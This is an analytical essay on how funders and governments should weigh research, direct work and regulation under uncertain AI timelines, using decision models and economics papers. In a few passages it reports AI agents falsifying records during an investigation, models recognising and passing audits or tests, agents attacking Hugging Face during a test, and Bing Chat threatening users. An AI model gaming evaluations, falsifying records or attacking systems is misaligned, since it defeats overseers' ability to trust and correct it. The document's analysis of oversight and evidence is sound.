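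### Deciding in advance what would move money

Funders can easily interpret an incident or a promising study as support for the grants they already make. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand what they expect to see if a programme works and if it doesn't.

Suppose a funder has $20 million to spend on either training methods meant to make models less deceptive or independent investigations of incidents. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the training methods work, in which case each $1 million does 10 units of good. Otherwise it does none. Each $1 million spent on investigations would do 3 units for certain. She should fund the training methods as long as their chance of working is above 30%.

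She could first pay for a surprise audit of models trained this way. She expects them to pass 80% of the time if the methods work and 30% of the time if they don't. A pass would raise her credence that the methods work from 40% to 64%. A failure would lower it to 16%, and she would switch to investigations. The audit raises the expected good per $1 million from 4 units to 4.7, so she could spend up to $3 million of her budget on it and still expect to do more good than without it.

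Now suppose the models can often recognise the audit, and pass 70% of the time even if the methods don't work. A failure would lower her estimate only to 31%. She would fund the training whatever the result, so the audit would be worth nothing to her.

Her full list might look like this.

| What she observes within two years | What she will do |
|---|---|
| Trained models fail a surprise audit | Move the training money to investigations |
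| Scores rise on the benchmarks that researchers used to develop the methods | Nothing |
| Investigators trace incidents at two companies to the same kind of training | Move a quarter of the money to fixing it |
| No incidents, and outsiders had full access to the companies' records | Lower her estimate of the risk and reduce the grants for investigations |
| No incidents, and outsiders had no access | Nothing |
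| No catastrophe | Nothing |

She also needs to decide how hard somebody must look before "no incidents" counts as evidence. The investigators spent six days on site instead of the two that OpenAI and METR first planned. Cotra says that on the second-to-last day they discovered the agents' efforts to falsify records.

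## A funder's choice between research and direct work as advanced AI approaches

The audits and investigations on the funder's list could take up to two years. If transformative AI arrives before they finish, their results may come too late to affect where any money goes. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, but she still has to decide how much to learn before then.

### A two-year study

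Suppose there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years. Suppose also that the hazard is constant, meaning that if it hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving in the next month is always the same. The chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is then 2^(−t/3), so a two-year study has a 63% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives.

If the funder stops all her grants until the study reports, she risks losing the use of her whole budget. Say the study costs 5% of the budget, and money she hasn't spent when AI arrives does no good. If the answer makes her grants more effective by a fraction g, she breaks even when

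0.63 × 0.95 × (1 + g) = 1

which gives g = 0.67. The answer has to make her grants 67% more effective, and that is an average over everything the study might find. If there is only a 30% chance that it changes her grants, which was Rethink Priorities' guess for its own reports, the new grants must do more than three times as much good as the old ones.

If the funder spends half the budget at once and holds back the rest, the required improvement on the half she holds back rises to 76%. That half still has a 37% chance of going to waste, and it must now cover the whole cost of the study.

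The required gain g is much smaller if she would have spent the later money later anyway. Many funders give a similar amount each year, because their income arrives yearly or because good organisations can grow only so fast. If she makes equal grants every year until AI arrives, 63% of her expected spending comes after the first two years. She can run the study alongside her grants without delaying any of them. If the study costs 5% of her expected spending, it pays for itself once 0.63 × g exceeds 0.05, or g exceeds 7.9%.

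A shorter study also helps. A six-month study would have an 89% chance of finishing in time, and even if all her grants waited for it, the answer would need to improve them by only 18% for the study to be worthwhile. A funder who expects advanced AI soon should therefore accept a rougher answer to get it quickly.

Grants often take a year or more to have any effect, but this lag doesn't change the calculation if the hazard is constant, because it lowers the value of early and late grants in the same proportion.

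### Ord on what to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked which kinds of work are worth more when done early and which when done late. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant threats less clearly, so someone who spends ten years making a certain kind of AI safe may find that it was the wrong kind, or that the industry would have solved the problem anyway.

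Some work is still better done early. Course setting, Ord's term for checking whether a movement is heading in the right direction and changing direction if it isn't, is worth more the further the movement still has to go. Training benefits every remaining year of a career. Growth can compound, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also can't start until earlier research is finished. He was least sure about this last reason, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

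Prioritization research is a form of course setting, so Ord's argument implies that it should come early and that most technical work on particular risks should come late. He thought it plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He made exceptions for early technical work that shows whether a risk is real, gives the field academic credibility or attracts people to it.

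The argument relied on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave the same chance by 2050. That left 25 to 35 years for better directions and new recruits to produce results. With three years left, a student who starts a doctorate may not finish it in time.

One reader objected that people who work on a problem early, while few others do, make up a larger share of the total effort. Another replied that they also do the easiest work first, which makes later people less productive, so the two effects should cancel out. This holds only if other people do work on the problem later.

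### Cotton-Barratt on an uncertain date

If AI comes early, nobody will have had time to do the safety work that would otherwise have been done later. Cotton-Barratt (2015) starts from this point in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* and compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later").

He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so an extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do before they need the answer. If a problem that needs an answer soon will get 100 researcher-years and a later one will get 1,000, an extra researcher-year adds ten times as much to the chance of solving the first.

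Write p for the probability of facing each problem and n for how relevant work done today will turn out to be, which allows for nearsightedness. The value of work on the soon problem relative to the later one is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the later scenario would get ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as work on the later one, even though the early scenario was less likely.

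A second model assumes that work done now attracts more work, and continues to do so until the deadline. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

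The estimates behind the medians varied so much that the first model's ratio ranges from about 0.1, using the lowest figures, to about 150, using the highest. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that using one colleague's estimates instead of another's might reverse the conclusion, and suggested that better estimates would be worth paying for. His firmest result is that neither scenario is worth thousands of times more than the other, so a funder shouldn't ignore either.

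His "soon" period ends in 2035, and few forecasters would now say AI is only a fifth as likely to arrive by then as in the following 50 years. If AI were equally likely to arrive in either period and nothing else had changed, the first model would give a ratio of 15. But many more people now work on AI that might arrive soon, which lowers the ratio.

### How fast to spend

Cotton-Barratt's models compare two scenarios but don't give a yearly budget. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model that does. In the model, a single funder controls all the money that effective altruists have set aside for AI risk and wants to maximize the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well.

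The funder has three stocks: money (M), research (R) and influence over AI developers (I). Each year she spends x_R on research and x_I on influence, and the rest of her money grows at rate r. With Cook's best guesses filled in, the stocks change as follows.

dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c(t) × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The exponents on spending give steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more new research (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). Research loses 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of under three years, though existing influence makes new influence cheaper. The factor c(t) falls as other groups compete for developers' attention, until influence costs 50 times what it did in 2015.

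Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives in a given year, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve, where l sets the steepness and S₀ is the preparedness needed for an even chance. The funder picks the spending schedule that maximizes the average of Q over the possible arrival dates, with a 2% yearly discount for other disasters that would make her work useless. Cook assumed she starts with $4 billion, which grows at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%.

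The table shows the share of her capital that the funder should have spent each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of success | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The last row gives ranges because the figures differ slightly between parts of the write-up. Cook and Corlouer estimate that actual spending was at most 3% a year, so it was too low in every case.

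Because the curve is S-shaped, greater difficulty favors saving if AGI is decades away, so that the funder can later afford to reach the steep part, where extra preparedness helps most. It favors spending at once if AGI is close, because saving is then no use. A richer funder should also spend a larger share of her money than a poorer one, because the steep part is within her reach.

The best schedule raises the discounted chance of success by 39%, compared with spending 4% a year for ever, if the problem is of medium difficulty and the median is 2030, but by under 2% if the problem is hard and the median is 2050. The best schedule is faster when the discount rate is higher, and slower when the funder's capital grows more slowly.

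About a month later, Cook tried random values for nearly all the inputs instead of single guesses. The best constant spending rate was now 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are still above actual spending at the time, but far below the 30% in the table. A funder who is unsure of nearly everything in the model has much less reason to spend quickly than one who is confident that AGI will arrive around 2030.

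The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". More than half of the fortune behind the $4 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within weeks of publication. The model's creators considered its biggest weakness to be that it leaves out safety research funded by others. It also assumes that a single funder makes all the decisions. A foundation with a tenth of the money has to consider how other funders will respond. If they are spending too slowly, it should spend faster than recommended in the table.

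In the model, "research" means technical work on AI safety, which counts as direct work here. The model has no variable for learning which grants are best, so it can't be used to work out how much to spend on prioritization. But it can be used to estimate how much research a pause would lose. Suppose the funder planned to spend $10 million on safety research in each of two years, but instead holds the first $10 million until a one-year study is finished. Spending all $20 million in the second year would produce 1.23 years' worth of research instead of two. The study would have to make that research 62% more productive to make up the difference, even if AI were certain not to arrive.

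### What has happened to timelines

When Cook chose his inputs in October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was 2040. In July 2026, the site's median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. The median forecast wait fell from about 18 years to about six in under four years.

Other forecasts from 2026 are much further apart. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median forecast of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has a median of 2050 for AGI under a demanding definition, assuming that AGI arrives this century.

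Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) argues that the disagreement is itself a reason for uncertainty. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. Kokotajlo's range is wide too. As of March, he saw a 28% chance that the kind of AI he forecasts would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring a 65% chance that it arrives at another time. When Wiblin interviewed Ord in August for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord's median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

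These forecasts concern different events, but each can serve as a rough deadline. The table repeats the earlier calculation for a two-year study that costs 5%.

| Median forecast | Years away | Chance that the study reports in time | Improvement needed if grants wait | Improvement needed if grants continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2030 | 4 | 71% | 49% | 7.1% |
| Metaculus, 2032 | 6 | 79% | 33% | 6.3% |
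| Ord, 2038 | 12 | 89% | 18% | 5.6% |
| Expert panel, 2050 | 24 | 94% | 12% | 5.3% |

The last column hardly changes. A funder doesn't have to settle the argument about timelines before commissioning a study unless she plans to stop making grants until the study is finished.

A constant hazard is only an approximation. With a median of 12 years, it implies a 16% chance of arrival within three years, but Ord puts it at 10%. The study therefore has a slightly better chance under his forecast than in the table.

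The years before a possible early arrival may also matter more than the probability of early arrival suggests. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* (2026) distinguishes the probability of each timeline from its leverage, the expected impact of a given strategy if that timeline is correct. Short timelines leave less time for others to help, which raises the leverage of anyone working now. But longer timelines give institutions more warning and more help from AI systems, and they give strategies such as outreach to students time to produce results.

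*Timelines to what?* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt assigns about 15% of what he calls decision importance to the period before 2029, 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to later years. A funder who made no grants until a study ended in December 2028 would miss the first 15%, so the study's answer would have to make her later grants about 24% more effective to justify the wait. If her work had three times as much leverage before 2029, they would have to be 61% more effective.

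### What AI systems can do in research now

A funder might avoid the choice by leaving the research to AI systems, if these systems will soon do it better and more cheaply than people, but the strongest claims about what the systems can do come from the companies that sell them.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the system's successes on four- to eight-hour tasks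 needed human intervention.

There is less independent evidence, and it is less favorable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one paper with a newer OpenAI model had a similar result. This suggests that agents can run experiments before they can judge how valuable the experiments are. However, two case studies from July can't establish how often agents fail, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

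Prioritization research depends heavily on that judgement. Software can check many mathematical proofs, and the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could see their scores on a benchmark, but no benchmark can show whether an agent has correctly compared bed nets with AI safety. The funder could already use AI systems to search the literature, build models and look for errors like the double-counted 70% in GiveWell's eyeglasses calculation, but she has much less reason to accept their conclusions about which cause to fund.

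### Which questions can wait

*Which questions can't we punt?* (February 2026), by researchers at Forethought, argues that people who study AI strategy should concentrate on questions that must be answered before AI multiplies the world's capacity for such research a hundredfold. After that, whatever people can add today will look tiny by comparison. The researchers guess that this will happen in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

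On this view, people can put off designing laws for a world of superintelligent agents, dividing up resources in space and working out the terms of deals with advanced AI systems. Questions that need work now include which checks on political power will stop working as AI spreads, which early choices will be hard to reverse, and which kinds of work AI should take over first. Some topics, such as the welfare of future AI systems, raise both kinds of question. The details can mostly wait, but the norms that people adopt now may be hard to change. The Forethought researchers would still spend a little on the questions they postpone, in case they are wrong about what can wait.

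They also want more work on basic concepts, because AI systems may learn to answer questions within an existing framework before they can devise a better one. This makes the case for funding foundational research on priorities stronger than its slow pace would suggest.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that people can't always leave the problems of rapid AI progress to later AI systems. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that use AI to hold power. If a small group seizes power before good AI advice is available, the advice may not reach anyone who can use it.

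A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* accepted the principle but thought the rule too strict. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it adds nothing. Human work on the question today then has 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50.5% of the value it would have had without AI. If the chance that AI does this work is 90%, the figure falls to about 11%. If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, people should do about half as much work on a question with a 50% chance of AI help as on an equally important one that AI won't help with, and about a tenth as much if the chance is 90%.

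The commenter thought that few questions deserve a probability above 90%, because outsiders may not have access to the best systems, the answer may be needed early so that people have time to absorb it, or AI may improve at engineering long before philosophy. Someone replying from Forethought's side questioned that ceiling, suggesting that people before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that the world would have far more capacity to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. They also pointed out that the value of today's work depends on how much anyone can do if the AI help never comes, which could be a lot or a little.

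The commenter's argument is better for a funder, who needs to know how much to spend on each question and can use a discount to work that out. But the reply is right that she should design the research for the scenarios in which it will be needed, because a study that is useful only with AI help does little to protect her if that help never comes.

The value of human work also depends on whether it adds to what AI will do or multiplies it, a distinction drawn in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. Suppose people have made 10 units of progress. If AI later adds 1,000 units, an eleventh human unit raises the total by 0.1%. If AI instead multiplies human progress by 100, the eleventh unit raises the total by 10%. Facts that an AI system could look up or work out are probably closer to the first case, while data that takes years to collect, such as trial results, may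 be closer to the second.

A funder who waits for AI to make research cheaper makes worse grants in the meantime. Suppose she gives away $20 million a year, and a quick study would cost $1 million today or $10,000 in five years, with AI doing most of the work. If the answer would make her grants 1% more effective, waiting loses her the equivalent of $200,000 in grants a year, or $1 million in all, which is about what she saves on the study. She should pay for the study now if she expects it to improve her grants by more than 1%. If cheap AI research is only two years away, the improvement would have to be more than about 2.5%.

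This works only if the cheap research arrives well before her deadline. AI systems that can do her research may arrive shortly before systems that transform the world, or at the same time. If the gap is six months, she will get excellent advice but have very little time to act on it.

### Acting, learning or waiting

The case for acting now is strongest for a funder who has good opportunities now and money she can't usefully spend later. She needn't be certain that AI is close, because under Cook and Corlouer's steep diminishing returns, a pause reduces her impact even without a deadline. But her current grants must be reasonably good. If they went to the wrong problem, spending faster would do no good, and if they made AI more dangerous, it would cause harm. Ord recommends hedging against AI arriving early, but he suspects that people who already work on AI may have gone beyond hedging and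 be betting on an early arrival.

Long projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and that there is only about a 20% chance of transformative AI within that time. A book therefore has about an 80% chance of being in time, so it needs to be only 25% better than a project with immediate effects. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

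Research now is worth funding if the funder's direct work will continue and she is ready to change it. Whichever of the forecasts she believes, the research then has to improve that work by an average of 5–8%, counting the cases where she ignores the answer. If she would act on the answer only 30% of the time, the improvement when she does act has to be 18–26%. Ord's course setting likewise helps only if the movement can still change direction. A foundation that has promised its money for the next four years has little use for a two-year study if it expects advanced AI in three.

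Of the funder's options, waiting requires the most things to go right. Her savings have to grow or research has to become much cheaper, and she then needs enough time to spend the money well. Forethought notes that investing in the leading AI companies pays best if advanced AI arrives soon, which is also when she would have the least time to use the profits.

Cook and Corlouer considered a case where a clear warning came six months before AGI. They guessed that a funder could spend only 10% of her money in that time, because some of it would be tied up in investments and she might doubt the warning. They also expected money to matter much less by then, since only a few researchers, perhaps inside the leading company, would have the information they needed. With their figures, doubling the research budget in those six months would produce about 3.5% more new research.

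## Governments' choice between regulating AI and waiting for evidence

A government deciding how to regulate AI faces much the same choice as the funder, but its decision binds everyone else too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, but if the government waits for stronger evidence, AI's abilities may jump suddenly and leave society unprepared, or even make it too late to limit the harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discussed the same dilemma a few months later.

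The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), adds that acting too early can entrench rules that don't work. Governments can therefore get stuck with a bad rule as well as with a harmful technology. Neither edition recommends particular policies.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that people who expect to learn more later should be reluctant to do anything they can't undo, even if they care only about expected value. They studied the development of wild land, which can still be built on later if it is left alone now, but can't be made wild again once it is built on. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

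Suppose a government can allow AI tutors in schools now or keep them out for a year. The tutors do 4 units of good a year, but there is a 30% chance that they also do 10 units of damage a year by leaving pupils less able to learn on their own. On average they do 4 − 3 = 1 unit of net good a year. By the end of the year, researchers will know whether the tutors do this damage, even if no school has used them.

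If schools can drop the tutors later, the government should allow them now. Allowing them gives an expected 1 unit of good this year. There is a 70% chance that schools will keep the tutors next year and get 4 units of good from them, which adds an expected 2.8 units and brings the total to 3.8. Waiting would give only the 2.8.

If schools can't drop the tutors, allowing them now is worth 1 unit a year, or 2 in all. Waiting is still worth 2.8, so it becomes the better choice. It gives up 1 unit this year but avoids a 30% chance of losing 6 units next year, and avoiding that risk is worth 1.8.

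Bans can be irreversible too. If the government could never repeal a ban on the tutors, the ban would bring nothing in either year, and the government should allow the tutors. A ban that expires after a year keeps the choice open if legislators would let it lapse.

### The case for slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may lead to a disaster, after which it does more harm than good wherever people use it. Some sectors that have adopted it cannot then switch back to the old one.

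Write Q_O and Q_N for what a sector produces with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N for their growth rates, and ρ for the discount rate. Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η the chance that a sector can't go back, and δ the damage as a multiple of the sector's output. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt it when

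Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the extra output from adopting now. The right side is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would lose from then on.

Every year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. μ falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt AI first.

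The example assumes that half of the sectors using the new technology couldn't go back to the old one, and that damage ranges from one to five times output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, it should take about 40 years to reach every sector. If it grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60 years.

Faster progress calls for slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster progress also makes the distant future more valuable, so a delay of a few years matters relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

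Much of the delay comes from assuming that the two technologies start out equally good. At 2.6% growth, the formula implies that no sector should adopt the new technology for about 18 years, and by then it is still only 11% better. If it were 50% better from the start, about an eighth of sectors should adopt it at once and all of them within about 29 years. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and call for caution.

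Companies left to themselves will adopt the technology too fast because they don't bear all the damage. A tax can correct this. At the start of the 2.6% example, if a disaster would cost other people an amount equal to the sector's whole output, the right tax is about 36% of that output.

But a single tax rate for every sector can't change which sectors adopt AI first. Social media companies might profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy, so they might adopt AI early when they should adopt it late. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on the free market by banning AI in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

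### Harms that people discover only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many people use the technology. They do so partly for simplicity and partly because they think people can recognise many misuses before the technology is widespread. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. In its main model, the harm is detectable only if people use AI, and the chance of detecting it in the first period equals the share of possible use that has gone ahead.

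If this is true of the AI tutors, keeping them out for a year teaches the government nothing. Suppose that schools can't drop the tutors once they have them, and that a share x of schools gets them in the first year. If no harm comes to light, the rest follow in the second. The expected total is then

1 + 2.8x − 1.8x²

which is highest when x is about 78%. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints a formula for this share that would give more than 100% here, but it doesn't follow from the payoffs he states.)

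The table shows the best share of schools in which to allow the tutors in the first year. At a 42% chance of harm, the tutors do slightly more harm than good on average, so a government that couldn't learn more about their effects would keep them out of schools.

| | 30% chance of harm | 42% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The government learns nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Research reveals the harm, and schools can stop | 100% | 0% |
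| Only use reveals the harm, and schools can stop | 100% | 100% |
| Research reveals the harm, and schools can't stop | 0% | 0% |
| Only use reveals the harm, and schools can't stop | 78% | 46% |

If schools can stop using AI and its harm can be discovered only through use, even a pessimistic government should go ahead with adoption immediately. If schools can't stop, learning through use makes an optimistic government more cautious and a pessimistic one less cautious.

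*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess before release. Gans thinks testing in advance works well for products that behave the same in use as in the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For instance, AI might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, and later help them by giving them new ways to learn.

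The 78% depends on his assumption that detection rises in step with use. If a trial in 5% of schools were certain to reveal the harm, it would be worth 2.76 units, even if those schools could never drop the tutors. Allowing the tutors in 78% of schools is worth only 2.09. A government should therefore prefer a small trial whenever it would reveal most of what wide use would. But a small trial can miss effects that appear only once nearly everyone has the technology.

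The government can also make AI adoption more reversible, as Gans (2024) called for in a commentary, or limit the damage it might do. At a 30% chance of harm, letting schools drop the tutors raises the expected total from 2.09 units to 3.8. If other policies instead cut the damage from 10 units to 6, allowing irreversible tutors at once would be worth 4.4 units and waiting for research only 2.8, before counting the cost of those policies.

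### Harm that nobody can undo

In both papers, irreversibility means that people are stuck with a harmful technology, but they survive and know what went wrong. An AI takeover could be worse. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect a takeover to be permanent and argue that it leaves no room for learning by trial and error.

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to limit exposure first therefore fits such a harm better than Gans's advice to speed up. But their account of learning doesn't fit it well, because they assume that a coming disaster is equally likely to strike in any year, however capable AI has become. Delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to run tests that could reveal the danger safely, or learns from incidents short of catastrophe.

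Slowing adoption may also come too late, because AI can do harm while it is still being tested. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so keeping them out of schools and offices would not have prevented the attack. For this kind of danger, a government needs rules on how companies develop and test AI as well as on who may use it.

Growiec and Prettner calculate that a government with a realistic dislike of risk should pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If it couldn't reduce the risk to zero, it might do better to give up transformative AI altogether. But if people's wellbeing can keep rising without limit as they get richer, the possible gains can outweigh extinction. No test of an AI system could show whether wellbeing can rise without limit, so some disagreement about whether to develop transformative AI would remain even if the government knew the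 exact risk.

### How much evidence to demand

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The same year, 17 researchers including Rishi Bommasani argued that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can stop governments from getting the evidence they need.

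They argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster to study before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded during launch.

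Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They found that the 17 researchers' article didn't disclose that five of them had ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't make its argument wrong. The history of tobacco shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but we can't judge from it whether a particular demand is reasonable.

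Despite their dispute, both sides want policy to help produce evidence. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article in *Science*, that policy should do this as well as follow the evidence, and they treat disagreement among experts as a reason to speed up the search for it. Casper and colleagues, who criticised the earlier article, want governments' first aim in regulating AI to be finding and studying its risks.

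They may still disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. Option value supports requiring strong evidence for policies that are hard to reverse, but the same standard should then apply to companies' decisions. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is also hard to reverse, because the developer can't take them back.

### Rules that produce evidence

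A reporting rule can make tests that companies already run much more useful. Suppose the developer of the AI tutors tests them three times. Harmless tutors always pass, while harmful ones pass each test half of the time. If the developer publishes only the passes, harmful tutors will have at least one published pass 87.5% of the time. If it must publish every result, harmful tutors will look harmless only when they pass all three tests, which happens 12.5% of the time.

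For a government deciding whether to allow the tutors for one year, catching harmful ones saves 6 units. The tests are therefore worth 0.3 × 0.125 × 6 = 0.225 units with selective publication and 0.3 × 0.875 × 6 = 1.575 units with full publication. Perfect information would be worth 1.8 units, so full publication provides most of the possible value without any new tests.

The developer might respond to a reporting rule by testing less. The information would be worth 0.9 units if it ran one test instead of three, and nothing if it ran none. The rule therefore works better alongside a minimum standard of testing, or with outside testers who choose the tests.

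Governments and companies can also agree in advance how they will respond to a finding. Bengio and colleagues describe such "if-then" commitments in the safety frameworks that 12 AI companies published or updated in 2025. For example, if a model could give novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. Several companies added safeguards that year because they couldn't rule out that their new models had reached such a threshold.

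A commitment of this kind makes a test more valuable, but a company can break or rewrite a voluntary promise. Bengio and colleagues report that companies have kept earlier ones unevenly. The test may also fail to trigger the commitment if a dangerous model detects that it is being tested.

The choice of default matters most when tests are inconclusive. Some frameworks require safeguards only after evidence of danger appears, while others require evidence of safety before release. If the evidence never becomes clear, the first kind allows an AI model to be released and the second blocks it. Requiring evidence of safety first suits irreversible harms. When harms are reversible and can be discovered only through use, this requirement could delay a useful product indefinitely.

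### What governments have asked for

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, sets requirements for developers of general-purpose AI. A 2025 code of practice advises developers of the most advanced models on evaluating risks and reporting serious incidents. Articles 91 to 93 let the European Commission demand documents from a developer and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model. The Commission can then require safeguards or have the model withdrawn from the market.

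These information requests are useful because the body that asks the questions can act on the answers. But they depend on the developer to supply the documents and on officials to know what to ask for. The power to evaluate the model provides a check on both.

California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents. This information could help legislators decide whether to make voluntary safeguards compulsory. Incident reports could also help other developers fix similar faults before they cause harm, without a new law. South Korea has introduced requirements for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors. Its experience could show which sectors need stricter rules and which could have looser ones, in line with Acemoglu and Lensman's recommendation that rules vary by sector.

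Illinois has an audit law, and audits could help a government decide whether it can rely on companies' own frameworks or needs to replace them. They wouldn't help with that decision if auditors confirmed only that the paperwork exists. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow these frameworks, partly because there are no standard audits. In February 2026 they thought it was too early to judge in detail how the European, Californian and South Korean laws would affect companies' practices or the harm that AI does.

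### Whether the reports are worth their cost

Some critics think that new duties will do more harm than the information they produce is worth. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. Gans worries that even the prospect of regulation could delay useful technology. He cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability might be extended. The study suggests that legal uncertainty can discourage innovation, but it is weak evidence against reporting rules, which need not make companies liable for anything new.

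As a rough calculation, suppose a reporting rule costs 20 large developers $2 million each a year, or $40 million in all. If the reports have a 2% chance each year of leading a government to a better decision, that decision has to be worth $2 billion for the rule to break even. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so this is less than $3 per user. Keeping one seriously harmful product off the market could plausibly be worth that much.

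If the rule also covered 2,000 smaller companies at $200,000 each, it would cost another $400 million a year. If the extra reports had the same 2% chance of leading to a decision, that decision would have to be worth $20 billion to justify the cost. Small companies are also less likely to build the systems that governments most need to know about. Casper and colleagues defend rules that apply only above a threshold of computing power or cost, which would spare most of these companies.

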